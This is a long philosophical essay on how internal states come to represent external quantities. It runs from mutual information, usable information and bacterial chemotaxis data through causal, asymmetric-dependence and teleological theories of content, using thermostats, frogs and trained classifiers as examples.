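The appropriate score depends on who or what uses the signal. The average suits a guard who can look out of the window and allow for the weather. The pooled score suits a relay that responds to every ring in the same way, so it is usually better for a simple device considered on its own. Worst-case scoring suits an owner whose opponent can choose the night. Worst-case scoring is useless over the set of all environments, because even Armstrong's robot fails in some of them, so a comparison across all environments needs weights, such as Armstrong's weighting by simplicity.

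Mutual information depends only on how often the states of X and x occur together, not on how those states are labeled. An alarm that is always right and a reversed alarm that is always wrong therefore both score 1 bit. Calling the reversed alarm's ringing false assumes that ringing stands for an intruder. A theory of content that starts from mutual information must get that assignment from something else.

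### Losses along a chain

Suppose the temperature of a room affects the current in a thermostat's wire only by bending the strip. Then the current cannot carry more information about the room than the bend does:

I(current; room) ≤ I(bend; room).

This is the data processing inequality, which holds for any chain in which each link depends on the source only through the link before. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), it guarantees that no computation on data can increase the data's mutual information with anything else. An amplifier can strengthen the current but cannot restore a distinction that the strip has lost. When a person gets a better estimate from a thermometer than a thermostat does, it is because the person adds information from outside the chain, for instance by noticing the sun on the casing.

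Biologists have measured how much information such a chain preserves in a living sensor. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves towards food by alternating straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Receptors on its surface respond to changes in the concentration of an attractant and alter the activity of CheA kinases, which are enzymes inside the cell. When the concentration is rising, the cell tends to run longer before it tumbles. The kinase activity can serve as X, and the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes can serve as x.

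In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured the influence of concentration changes on a cell's swimming, as a rate in bits per second. They separated this from the influence of the swimming on the concentration changes, because mutual information would include both. A swimming cell causes the changes that it meets, so the two would share information even in a cell that ignored its receptors, just as a furnace on a timer shares information with the temperature of the room that it heats.

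One study tracked free-swimming bacteria to find out how the signal varies. It then held other cells still, raised and lowered the attractant by 10% ten times each, and used a fluorescence method to record the kinase response in 442 single cells. Random noise was measured in 262 cells at a constant concentration. In gradients that extend over millimetres to centimetres, the kinases receive only about 0.01 bits of information per second. A cell would need about 1 bit per second to determine before each tumble whether the concentration was rising. Even so, the cells climbed at 66% of the highest speed that any run-and-tumble swimmer could reach with the information they received. This speed limit grows with the square root of the information rate, so 0.01 bits per second is enough for a cell to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

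The kinases cannot hold more information than the molecules that reach the receptors, by the data processing inequality. Biologists had widely assumed that *E. coli* comes close to this physical limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, using the attractant aspartate at three background concentrations. In shallow gradients, the kinase activity held about a hundredth of the relevant information in the arriving molecules, and the rest was lost to noise inside the cell. The fraction rose to about a tenth in the steepest gradient, mainly because a perfect counter of molecules gains little there. The loss has a smaller effect on behaviour, since a simulated cell that used all the arriving information climbed only a few times faster, according to the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026).

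These results count against reading Armstrong's "predicts well" as a high score in bits. A variable that carries a hundredth of a bit per second about the gradient predicts it very badly from moment to moment, but the bacterium can still use it to reach food. Shea's weaker requirement, that X change the probability of x enough for the task, fits the bacterium better.

Measurements in animal cells illustrate the difference between pooled and separate scoring. Many animal cells use a chain of proteins called the ERK pathway to control growth, movement and specialisation. Grabowski, Czyż and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to the rate of information transmission through the MAPK pathway*, start from the finding that ERK and another pathway, NF-κB, transmit only 1 bit about the level of a stimulus, which at best separates strong stimulation from weak. Earlier measurements over whole populations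 had put ERK below 1 bit. Kramar, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Single cells can resolve graded stimuli*, used brief pulses of light to switch on the receptors and compared single cells with the population. Single cells transmitted over 2 bits, but they differed greatly from one another.

Each cell is like one environment for the alarm. A cell may respond consistently to weak and strong pulses while its neighbour responds just as consistently on a different scale. An observer who does not know which cell a response came from can therefore learn much less from it about the pulse. *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway* makes the general point that variation between cells reduces the information available to an observer who does not know the channel's parameters. If a cell's later parts are adjusted to its own earlier parts, the single-cell figure is the better guide to what that cell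 can do.

The amount of information a sensor conveys also depends on the time allowed. In the computational model of Grabowski and colleagues, the information in a sequence of pulses grew almost in proportion to the sequence's length. *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour* gives a lower limit for the pathway in its title, and cites rates of up to tens of bits per second for single neurons. A figure in bits for a sensor therefore means little without the range of stimuli, the time allowed and the population measured.

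### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information is defined as if the reader of X had unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues use the example of intercepted coded messages to illustrate the problem. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but an officer who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

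Their remedy begins with a set of prediction rules, V, that the reader is able to use. Each rule turns a value of X into probabilities for x. For each rule, one takes the probability that it gave to what really happened, calculates −log₂ of that probability, and averages over all cases. The result is large when the rule often gives a low probability to the truth. The lowest average that any rule in V achieves is the uncertainty that remains for this reader, H_V(x|X). The lowest average without access to X is H_V(x). The usable information is

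I_V(X→x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x|X).

The set V must include rules that ignore X, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions of a standard kind, it gives the variance explained by a linear regression. The sensor that reports the distance from 20 degrees therefore carries 1 bit of usable information for a reader who can consider two temperatures at once, but none for a reader who can only fit a straight line.

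Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decoding a message adds no mutual information, but it can make the message useful to an officer who reads only plain text. This helps explain much of the processing in perceptual systems. The pattern of light on the guard's retina already contains all the information his eyes can give him about people in the greenhouse. The later stages of his visual system cannot add to this information and may lose some of it, but they put the rest into a form that he can act on. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the converse point that a highly nonlinear code may contain a lot of information but little that a given reader can use. Researchers who decode quantities from neural networks must also choose a reader.

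One objection is that someone has to choose V. This is harmless for an engineer, but grounding is not supposed to rely on an outside interpreter. One answer is to let the next part of the system determine V. In a simple thermostat, the current goes to a switch with two positions. However finely the current varies with the temperature, the switch can use at most 1 bit at a time, which is whether the current is above or below a threshold. This approach also changes the result for the swapped wires. A listener who can only treat a ring as a sign of an intruder, or ignore it, gets 1 bit from the normal alarm and none from the reversed one.

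The measure can also be calculated for a single occasion. Suppose a reader knows that the alarm has a 10% error rate on windy nights and, before listening, gives an intruder a probability of 0.5. If the alarm is silent, the probability falls to 0.1. If an intruder is in the greenhouse anyway, the reader's surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability, is 3.32 bits instead of 1, so the alarm's value that night is −2.32 bits. When the alarm is right, its value is 0.85 bits, and the average over all windy nights is the 0.531 bits found before. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value for a computer model means the model does better by ignoring the input.

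This comes closer to measuring error than the average does, because it identifies the nights when the alarm misled its reader. But misleading a reader is different from being false. The reversed alarm never misleads someone who knows its wires are swapped, even though its label is wrong every time.

### Usher's comparison of contents

The psychologist Marius Usher tried to derive the labels from the statistics. His proposal, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), is that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set the theory out as two conditions. An internal state R represents a kind of thing S if and only if

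P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other kind of thing S′, and

P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other internal state R′.

The first condition is that nothing else sets off the internal state R as reliably as the thing S does. The second is that no other internal state makes S as probable as R does. Both come from the single-case version of mutual information, log₂ of P(R|S)/P(R), which equals log₂ of P(S|R)/P(S). When one compares different things for the same internal state, P(R) is constant, so the ranking depends only on P(R|S). When one compares different internal states for the same thing, P(S) is constant, so the ranking depends only on P(S|R). Because only the order of the probabilities matters, a state can represent S even if it sometimes occurs without S.

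Usher's theory works best for animals that are easily alarmed. Suppose a predator is near on 1% of occasions. An animal's alarm state occurs on 90% of those occasions, but also on 20% of the others, when the wind moves the grass. About 96% of its alarms are then false. If a state represented its most frequent cause, the alarm state would represent wind. On Usher's theory it represents predators, because a predator sets it off more reliably than wind does, and because a predator is more probable when the animal is alarmed than when it is calm. Usher (2004) mentions a case of this kind in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* and concludes that misrepresentation is a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain and need not involve any malfunction.

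Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) keeps only the first of these conditions, applies it to an individual's actual encounters, and restricts it to natural kinds. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which one kind causes a mental symbol in four of six encounters, a second in all three, and a third in one of four. On Rupert's theory, the symbol stands for the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often.

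Decoys are a harder problem for Usher's account than false alarms. Artiga and Sebastián describe a harmless dronefly that has evolved to look like a honeybee, so that predators leave it alone. If the bees then evolve to look less like typical bees, droneflies will set off the predator's "bee" state more reliably than bees do, and by the first condition the state will represent droneflies. That would leave unexplained why the predator refuses to eat a harmless fly. The same problem arises for the greenhouse camera if the owner stores a heated mannequin there, because the mannequin triggers the camera every time, while some intruders crouch behind the plants and escape detection. A defender could say that the predator's state represents only a bee-like appearance, which may be right for a simple animal. Artiga and Sebastián reply that people may confuse the two insects just as often and can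 still think about bees.

A related difficulty is how narrowly to describe S. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, observes that a judgement such as "there is a tuba" correlates best with a tuba at close range in good light, though the judgement is not about the light. Similarly, "a person standing in the open at noon" sets off the guard's response more reliably than "a person" does. One could restrict the candidates to suitably general ones, but it is hard to choose these without already knowing what the guard's state is about. The data processing inequality adds to the problem, because the current in a thermostat's wire always carries at least as much information about the strip as about the room, so the comparison tends to favour whatever is nearest in the causal chain.

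The second condition also allows only one state to represent each content. If an owner installs both a camera and a door alarm, and a person is slightly more likely to be there when the camera goes off than when the alarm does, then the alarm cannot represent intruders. Artiga and Sebastián make this objection using sight and hearing, which can both represent the path of one moving object. Relaxing the condition to allow ties does not help much, because the two probabilities are rarely exactly equal.

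On Usher's theory, a state's content depends on how the state behaves now, so retraining can change it. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which neurons in monkeys' frontal cortex at first responded to cats and later, after training on a new task, to a different feature of the pictured animals. The theory implies that these neurons now represent the new feature. This is reasonable for a retrained neuron, but less so for the predator, whose "bee" state would change its meaning because of what happened to the bees, with no change in the predator.

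### Information that a system needs to survive

Shannon deliberately set aside what messages mean, and both mutual information and its usable variant treat all correlations alike. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to separate the correlations that matter to a system from the rest. They count information as semantic if the system needs it to continue existing.

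To apply the method, a scientist divides the world into a system and its environment, chooses a length of time, and specifies how the states of the two are related at the start. The scientist then chooses a viability function, which measures to what degree the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, reasoning that a system that persists stays within a small range of states, while one that falls apart can end up in a vast number of them.

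The scientist then lets the system run, measures its viability, and repeats the process after scrambling. Complete scrambling pairs the same systems with the same environments at random, which destroys all mutual information between them. The drop in viability is the value of the information. Moving rocks between fields barely changes how many of them are dust a year later. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are much the same after an hour. But birds moved to random forests after hiding food cannot find it, and more of them die within the year. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled.

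Complete scrambling does not show which part of the information affects viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places its food is in, and another 1,000 bits about things that do not affect its survival. To find the useful part, they scramble selectively, merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without changing viability. In this example, it leaves 1 bit out of 1,001, and that bit is the semantic information. The content of a given state of the system is then the set of probabilities that the state still gives for the environment after this scrambling.

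A second version of the method, for sensors, scrambles the flow of information from the environment while the system is running. A bacterium that follows a gradient would get a positive score. A thermostat would probably score about as low as a rock, since a thermostat cut off from its room for a year is as intact as any other. If the scientist instead counts the whole house as the system, including pipes that burst when they freeze, the score could be substantial, even though the thermostat's bent strip is the same.

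Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the viability function comes from the scientist, not from the system. They reply that, unlike a goal such as profit, it applies to any physical thing, and that an agent must nearly always continue to exist to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to choose survival if one has to choose a single goal for everything, but it is still too narrow as an account of content. If a guard's correct belief about who is in the greenhouse makes no difference to whether the guard survives, the method discards it along with the 1,000 bits. The account also doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong, since a set of probabilities is not false when the food turns out to be in the less likely place.

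## Indication, error and function

A score in bits measures a sensor's performance over many occasions, but a theory of content also has to explain how the sensor can be wrong on a single occasion.

### Why tracking leaves no room for error

On the crudest causal theory, an internal state represents dogs if and only if dogs are its only cause. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in a person, but one evening a fox causes it too. Most people would say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But foxes are now among the causes of the state, so on this theory its content cannot be "dog". The content that fits all the causes is "dog or fox", which is true of the fox, so on this theory the person has made no mistake.

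The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Besides foxes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories lists hallucinogens, electrodes in the brain, and the question of what kind of animal people call Fido, which brings dogs to mind when no animal is present. Someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question has not made a mistake, so a theory has to exclude some causes from the content even when they produce no error. For a thermostat, the crude theory gives the bend of the strip the content "the room is warm, or the sun is on the casing, or someone is holding a candle nearby", so the thermostat is never wrong.

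The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a careful analysis of the relation between a reliable sign and what it is a sign of, which he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state of type R indicates on a particular occasion that C is the case if and only if C is in fact the case and, given certain background conditions,

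P(C|R) = 1.

Dretske called the background conditions channel conditions. For a thermostat, they might be that the wire is intact and only the air in the room warms the strip. An earlier version of his analysis referred to what an observer already knew. He had to change this when he turned to content, because knowledge itself has content.

Suppose a thermostat's strip bends past a mark when the strip reaches 20 degrees. On a calm evening, when the channel conditions hold, a bend past the mark guarantees that the room is at 20 degrees or more, so the bend indicates this. The next morning, the sun warms the casing and the strip bends past the mark while the room is at 17 degrees. The bend does not falsely indicate a room at 20 degrees, because the definition requires whatever is indicated to be the case. If we relax the channel conditions to admit sunny mornings, a bend past the mark no longer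 guarantees a warm room, even in the evening. It guarantees only that the room is warm or the sun is on the casing, which is true that morning. So the bend that morning indicates either nothing about the room or something true, depending on the channel conditions.

Ryder gives the example of a thermometer that reads 10 when the temperature is 12, because some of the alcohol has leaked out through a small hole in the glass. Unless one assumes that the glass is intact, a reading of 10 guarantees, and so indicates, only a long disjunction that covers everything that can go wrong with the thermometer: the glass is intact and it is 10 degrees, or there is a hole of one size and it is 10.5 degrees, or there is a hole of another size and it is 11 degrees, and so on.

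Dropping the guarantee solves only part of the problem. Under Shea's definition, the bend carries information about a warm room if it makes a warm room more probable, which it can do even on a morning when the room is cold. But the bend also makes sunshine on the casing more probable. If the strip represents sunshine rather than a warm room, its representation is correct that morning. The raised probabilities do not determine which of the two it represents.

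### Causes in normal conditions

One repair is to let only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine the content. The philosopher Dennis Stampe introduced the idea in 1977. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, although a tree may add no ring in a very bad year. A person's "dog" state would represent dogs because dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way. A fox at dusk can cause it too, but dusk is not a normal condition for recognising animals, so the state does not represent foxes and the person can be wrong in taking the fox for a dog.

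The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories explains two objections from Fodor. If only dogs cause the state in good light, its content could equally be "dog" or "dog in good light". And even if the state does mean "dog" in good light, it need not mean the same at dusk. Dogs and foxes both cause it then, so one could say that it means "dog or fox" at dusk, which would make the person right at both times.

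The normal conditions are also hard to specify without circularity. Ryder points out that recognising a tuba may require good light, but recognising a star requires darkness. Listing the conditions in which a state works well therefore requires knowing what the state is about, which those conditions were supposed to determine.

Errors also happen in normal conditions. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, describes someone who sees a white surface under red light and takes it to be red. The person's eyes are healthy, and coloured light is part of the ordinary human environment. Similarly, a thermostat opposite an east-facing window misreads the room's temperature every clear morning, when the sun reaches it. A defender of the theory could call those mornings abnormal, but the only apparent reason to do so is that the thermostat makes an error then.

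Normal conditions look much like the environment set E in Armstrong's definition of a symbol, since both specify the circumstances in which X and x should agree. But Armstrong lets anyone choose E to suit the question at hand, while a theorist of content cannot leave the choice of normal conditions to whoever is asking, because the content would then depend on that person.

Fodor's second objection does not affect Armstrong, because his definition does not give X a content that it keeps outside E. Calling the bend a symbol for temperature on calm evenings makes no claim about mornings. The normal-conditions theorist needs the content to carry over from evening to morning, because the thermostat goes wrong in the morning. Armstrong avoids the objection by explaining less than the normal-conditions theorist tries to explain.

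### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution makes no use of normal conditions or of history. His idea was that mistaken uses of a state depend on correct uses, while correct uses do not depend on mistaken ones. A state means "dog" if three things hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if the other things did not.
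3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

In Ryder's example, carrots can cause the "pencil" state because they sometimes look like pencils, so if pencils did not cause the state, carrots would not either. But pencils would still cause it if carrots looked quite different. The state therefore means pencils, and a carrot that causes it produces an error. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell because they already salivated at food. Without this condition, their salivation would mean "food".

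By Fodor's conditions, the bend in the thermostat's strip seems to mean only that the strip is warm. For it to mean that the room is warm, sunshine on the casing would have to bend the strip only because warm rooms do. But a glass cover that kept out the room's air and let in the sun would break only the room's connection to the bend, and a sunshade would break only the sun's, so neither connection depends on the other. Both depend on the fact that heat in the strip bends it. The sun therefore causes no error, since it does warm the strip. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories derives a similar result for a person, on the admittedly unrealistic assumption that a single visual pattern connects dogs with the "dog" state. Assuming a single link is realistic for a thermostat with one strip.

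The main objection is that Fodor's theory seems to presuppose meaning. Fodor wanted to explain why a brain state means "dog" by the fact that a fox can cause it only because dogs can. But it is hard to see why a fox's effect would depend on dogs in this way. The obvious explanation is that the state already means "dog" and the person mistakes the fox for a dog.

A related difficulty is that an electrode in the right place could cause the event whether or not dogs ever did, which violates the second condition. Fodor replied that his conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, so a state that fails them may still have content for another reason. As Ryder notes, this makes the theory much less interesting, and if an electrode or a blow to the head can produce each of our mental states, the theory may not apply to any of them.

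### Selected functions

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indication cannot be false, but a state can misrepresent by failing to perform this function. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it no longer can. Similarly, if a thermostat's strip has the function of indicating room temperature, it misrepresents that temperature when direct sunlight bends it, even if this happens often.

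A function has to be more than a useful effect. Rubner points out that a corkscrew can hold a door open and an abnormal heartbeat can help a doctor diagnose a disease, but these effects are not their functions. Most theorists explain the difference by history. On the philosopher Larry Wright's version, an effect of a thing's being there is its function if the effect also explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a noise. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Theorists usually count only the recent past, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Functions defined by this kind of history are called selected functions, and the selection may be by natural selection, learning or a designer's choice.

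A selected function can also determine which of several quantities an instrument is about. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, and people could use the column to measure either.

A drawback of Dretske's version is that it still relies on indication, which requires a guarantee. If wind easily alarms an animal, its alarm state has never guaranteed that a predator was near, so it is hard to see how evolution could have favoured the state for guaranteeing this. One could add calm weather to the channel conditions, but would then have to justify those conditions.

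The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this problem by starting with the signal's user. In her theory, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has adapted to each other. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped beavers survive in the past only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. More generally, a signal represents whatever had to be true for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why the response still exists. A splash can therefore mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as diving has saved enough beavers.

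In this theory, a signal's content varies systematically with the signal. A splash an hour later and further down the river means danger at that time and place. A honeybee's dance varies in more ways, since the length and direction of part of it correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The other bees reach the nectar in the usual way only if this correspondence holds.

### The frog

Much of the argument about functions concerns a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are often flies, which it eats, but it will also snap at a passing shadow. Fodor used the example against function theories. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, snapping at such things and snapping at flies would help it equally. One could then describe its detector as having either function, and the detector's content would depend on which description one chose.

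According to Millikan, the frog's signal means that food is present. The mechanisms that shoot out the tongue are the signal's consumer, and their function is to feed the frog. They have done this only when food was in front of the frog, whatever the food looked like. The signal is therefore false when the frog snaps at a shadow.

The philosopher Karen Neander also based content on functions, but she reached a different conclusion because she looked at how the signal arises. In her view, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if the animals have it, and frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value. They respond to size, darkness and movement, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. If a fly-sized object turns out to be inedible, the frog has still seen it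 correctly. The frog can be wrong in other cases, for instance when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

Each of these answers has met objections. If the content Millikan assigns to the frog's signal includes everything the frog's success required, it seems to be something like "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby", since an infected fly or a hungry crow could kill the frog. She replied that the frog's visual system cannot have the function of producing such a specific signal, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about infections or crows. This reply isn't fully convincing, because if a small moving shape makes food more likely, it usually makes healthy food more likely too.

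Neander's answer fits the usual scientific explanation of vision, in which an animal represents an object's visible surface before anything deeper about it. Shea objects that she ties error too closely to faults inside the animal. A system's function can depend on its surroundings, so the system can fail because of them even when all its parts are working. He thinks the frog's signal represents a fly at a particular location, because the signal's correlation with flies explains how the frog's behaviour became established. He doesn't expect such a simple system to distinguish between flying insects and flying nutritious objects.

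The two accounts may suit different explanations. An explanation of how a frog picks out its target has to include what its eyes respond to, while an explanation of why frogs have the reflex has to mention food. But if both contents are acceptable, whether the frog is wrong about the shadow depends on what someone wants to explain, a result that function theorists had hoped to avoid.

Another question is whether a whole species can be wrong. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss the philosopher John Haugeland's example of birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Their detector is limited, so they also avoid butterflies with red and green stripes, which are generally edible. Haugeland thought the birds do not mistake the stripes for yellow, because only how the detector normally works could make yellow its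 target, and it normally responds to the stripes too. A function theorist can reply that evolution preserved the detector because it helped the birds avoid poisonous butterflies. Avoiding the striped ones never helped them and was only a side effect. The same reply applies to a thermostat model that always reads too high in the sun, because people do not buy it for that error.

### Functions from design, learning and training

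On this view, the thermostat's strip gets its function from the people who made and installed it. They wanted it to respond to the temperature of the room, so on a sunny morning it misrepresents the room's temperature. Shea accepts that design can be a source of functions but excludes it from his explanation of original content, because a designer's intentions depend on the designer's own mental states. The thermostat's errors are therefore errors by someone else's standard, and whether such a device represents anything in its own right is a separate question.

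The functions of a person's internal states come from evolution and learning. Evolution may well explain the feeling of heat, but the ability to estimate temperature in degrees has to be learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories notes that natural selection is unlikely to have acted on individual concepts, since people would then have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars.

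Fodor also objected to the idea that states get their functions from learning. Suppose a child learns to apply the "dog" state to dogs and, after the learning ends, sees a fox that causes the same state. If the fox had appeared a day earlier, it would have caused the state during training. So one might say that the child learned "dog or fox" all along, unless one appeals to the teacher's intention, which is itself a mental state with content. There is also no clear moment at which learning ends.

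One can answer the first part of this objection by appealing to the child's actual learning history. The child's state became established because of encounters with dogs and their consequences, and a fox that never came played no part in that. What matters is how the teacher's responses affected the child, not what the teacher had in mind. The second part is less serious for a theory in which functions can change gradually as learning continues.

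Shea's account of learning fits this answer. In one experiment he discusses, people gained 100 points for touching a green circle on a screen and lost 100 for touching a red circle that overlapped it. They learned from the results to touch mainly the part of the green circle outside the overlap. That learning explains why they reach where they do, and the explanation needn't include why points matter to them. Similarly, if a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, whatever role evolution played.

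A trained machine arguably gets functions in the same way. A program might learn to detect people in pictures of a greenhouse. After each mistake, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the error. If an internal variable remains because its response to people lowered the error, it meets Wright's definition, even if no programmer planned it or knows that it exists.

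A program may acquire functions of its own through learning, even though its programmers chose the pictures and the measure of error. A parent also chooses when to smile, and the child's learning still gives the child its own functions. The comparison is not exact, because the child's clapping is part of a life with other needs, and a program may have nothing comparable.

Training can also give a variable a function that no one intended. If every training picture showing a person was taken at night, a variable that responds to darkness would reduce the error as well as one that responds to people. The programmers designed the system to detect people, but training may have preserved this variable because it detects darkness. Shea allows functions from different sources to conflict. His example is a glow-worm that someone uses as a light-sensitive switch to turn on the heating at dusk, a purpose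 unrelated to the worm's evolution.

Armstrong's superintelligent robot is harder to assess because he described what it can do and how strongly it is motivated to record the right temperature, but not how it came to exist. A function theorist would need to know whether it was designed, trained or both before deciding what its internal variable represents.

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself formed in a swamp by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no designer, ancestors or past learning, but Davidson's friends and family could not tell the two apart. On a theory that derives functions from history, none of Swampman's parts has a function, so he has no beliefs or perceptions, even about the tree in front of him. Many people find this absurd, and Ryder calls it probably the most common reason for rejecting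 function theories.

Neander replied that in nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so people have learned to infer functions from such intricacy. This habit, she argued, misleads them when they imagine a case with no selection. She and Millikan also compared their claim to the discovery that water is H2O. Water could not exist without H2O, though in 1700 people could naturally think otherwise. Likewise, a Swampman with beliefs may be impossible even if we can imagine one.

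The philosopher David Papineau has argued that function theories concern only what mental states are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is not a counterexample to them. Critics answer that this concedes too much, because if a state could have content without any selection, it is unclear how content could consist in selected functions.

Other theorists define function without reference to history. On one such view, a part's function is how parts of its kind typically contribute to survival or reproduction, when they contribute at all. Rubner notes that hearts would then have the function of pumping even if the world had begun five minutes ago. Sperm would have the function of fertilising eggs, although most never do. This view has a problem if every heart suddenly becomes unable to pump. A theorist must then either say that hearts have lost the function, which is odd, or refer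 to what they did before, which brings history back in. Shea rejects the related idea that functions are effects that would bring future benefits, because almost anything could be beneficial in some circumstances and future benefits can't explain why a part exists now.

Shea's theory, which relies on what he calls task functions, keeps a role for history but requires very little of it. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by its contribution to an organism's survival. Deliberate design can take the place of this history.

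He illustrates this with a small machine that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. It rolls along the workbench and always stops at the same place. If an accident inside the machine made it stop somewhere else, nothing would determine whether it had failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. But if there is a power source at the first place and the machine has already recharged there, having reached that place helps explain why the machine is still running. Stopping elsewhere is then a failure, which a wrong internal reading can explain.

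Shea applies the same reasoning to two monkeys that come into existence by chance. One reaches for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. On his view, neither monkey's states have content at first, so neither monkey gets anything right or wrong. The first monkey's states begin to have content once reaching for grapes has fed it and reinforced its behaviour. Shea considers the initial lack of content much easier to accept than the usual view, on which a creature without evolutionary history would have no content even after a long life of learning.

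This reply works well for the machine and the monkeys' motor systems. It works less well for Swampman, because Shea's theory does not cover beliefs or conscious states. People are troubled that Swampman would apparently see the tree and have thoughts about it from the start. This intuition is much weaker for simpler things. If lightning assembled a thermostat by chance, few people would object to the claim that its strip had no function until somebody mounted it on a wall.

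### Functions and correlation scores

Unlike a correlation score, a function theory applies to single occasions. Mann and Pain explain that a correlation is a measure over types of events, such as the ages of trees and the numbers of their rings. It summarises many individual pairings, none of which is true or false. The greenhouse alarm's score of 0.531 bits on windy nights therefore does not show that its silence on one of those nights was false. Even a negative score for a single night shows only that the alarm misled its reader. Someone who knows that the alarm's function is to ring for intruders can call its silence false if an intruder was there.

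The function also specifies what each signal stands for, which mutual information leaves out. The alarm with swapped wires is wrong every time, because its installer meant the ringing to stand for an intruder.

Signals can also be correct by accident, and Mann and Pain, following Millikan, think a theory of content should be able to explain this. Suppose the wind blows open the greenhouse door and sets off the alarm just as a burglar climbs through the window. The alarm correctly signals that someone is inside, but only by luck. In a correlation score, this counts as a success. A function theorist can say that the signal was true but that the alarm did not work in the way that normally makes it useful.

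A score shows how well a device does its job. Two thermostats may have the same function, and their readings the same content, even though one is accurate to a tenth of a degree and the other has been stuck for years. Only a comparison of their readings with the room's temperature, over a stated set of environments, shows which is worth keeping. Anyone can make this comparison for a device of unknown origin, for an iron railing whose function is not to register temperature, or for Swampman in his first second of existence, when he would get the same score as Davidson.

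Once the function determines x and what each state of X is supposed to stand for, one can count the errors over any E. This works for a thermostat, whose makers can say what they wanted it to measure. It works less well for the frog, because the function leaves several candidates for x. One could calculate a score for food and another for small, dark, moving things, but the higher score would not show which one the frog's signal is about.

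## Which external quantity a variable stands for

An internal variable that matches one external quantity usually matches others as well. The frog's signal matches both food and small, dark, moving shapes, and the ringing of a door alarm matches both intruders and a broken circuit. One can also invent a quantity that has nothing to do with greenhouses but matches the alarm on every night on record. Under Armstrong's definition, X is a symbol for each of these quantities as long as the match is good, so saying that X stands for one in particular requires a further reason.

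### Black cats and white dogs

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong imagined training a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. The trainer may think the network is learning to classify animals when it is learning to classify colours. Over the training pictures, the network's output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, so the output is a symbol for both. Mutual information cannot distinguish them either, because "cat" and "black" always occur together in those pictures.

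In the training pictures, every cat is black and nothing else is. Armstrong therefore called "cat" and "black" synonyms within the training environment, and held that it makes no real sense to ask there which of the two the network's output stands for. Labelling the output "cat", "black" or a mixture of both would be equally good. To separate the labels, somebody has to show the network a white cat or a black dog.

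He explained this with what he called a web of connotations, the features that go with a concept in a given set of environments. The web of "cat" includes blackness in the training pictures but not in the world at large, where it includes having paws and giving birth to live young. The web can also change over time. For example, live birth will drop out of it if people one day produce most cats in artificial wombs.

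Armstrong is right about the scores, but his verdict leaves out how the network would respond to a white cat. That response is fixed once training ends, even if nobody ever shows the network one. Unchecked responses like this have caused classifiers to fail in practice. Armstrong can account for them by adding white cats and black dogs to E. If the network then classifies the white cat as a dog and the black dog as a cat, "black" is the better label. If its output is uncertain for both, perhaps no ordinary word fits that output.

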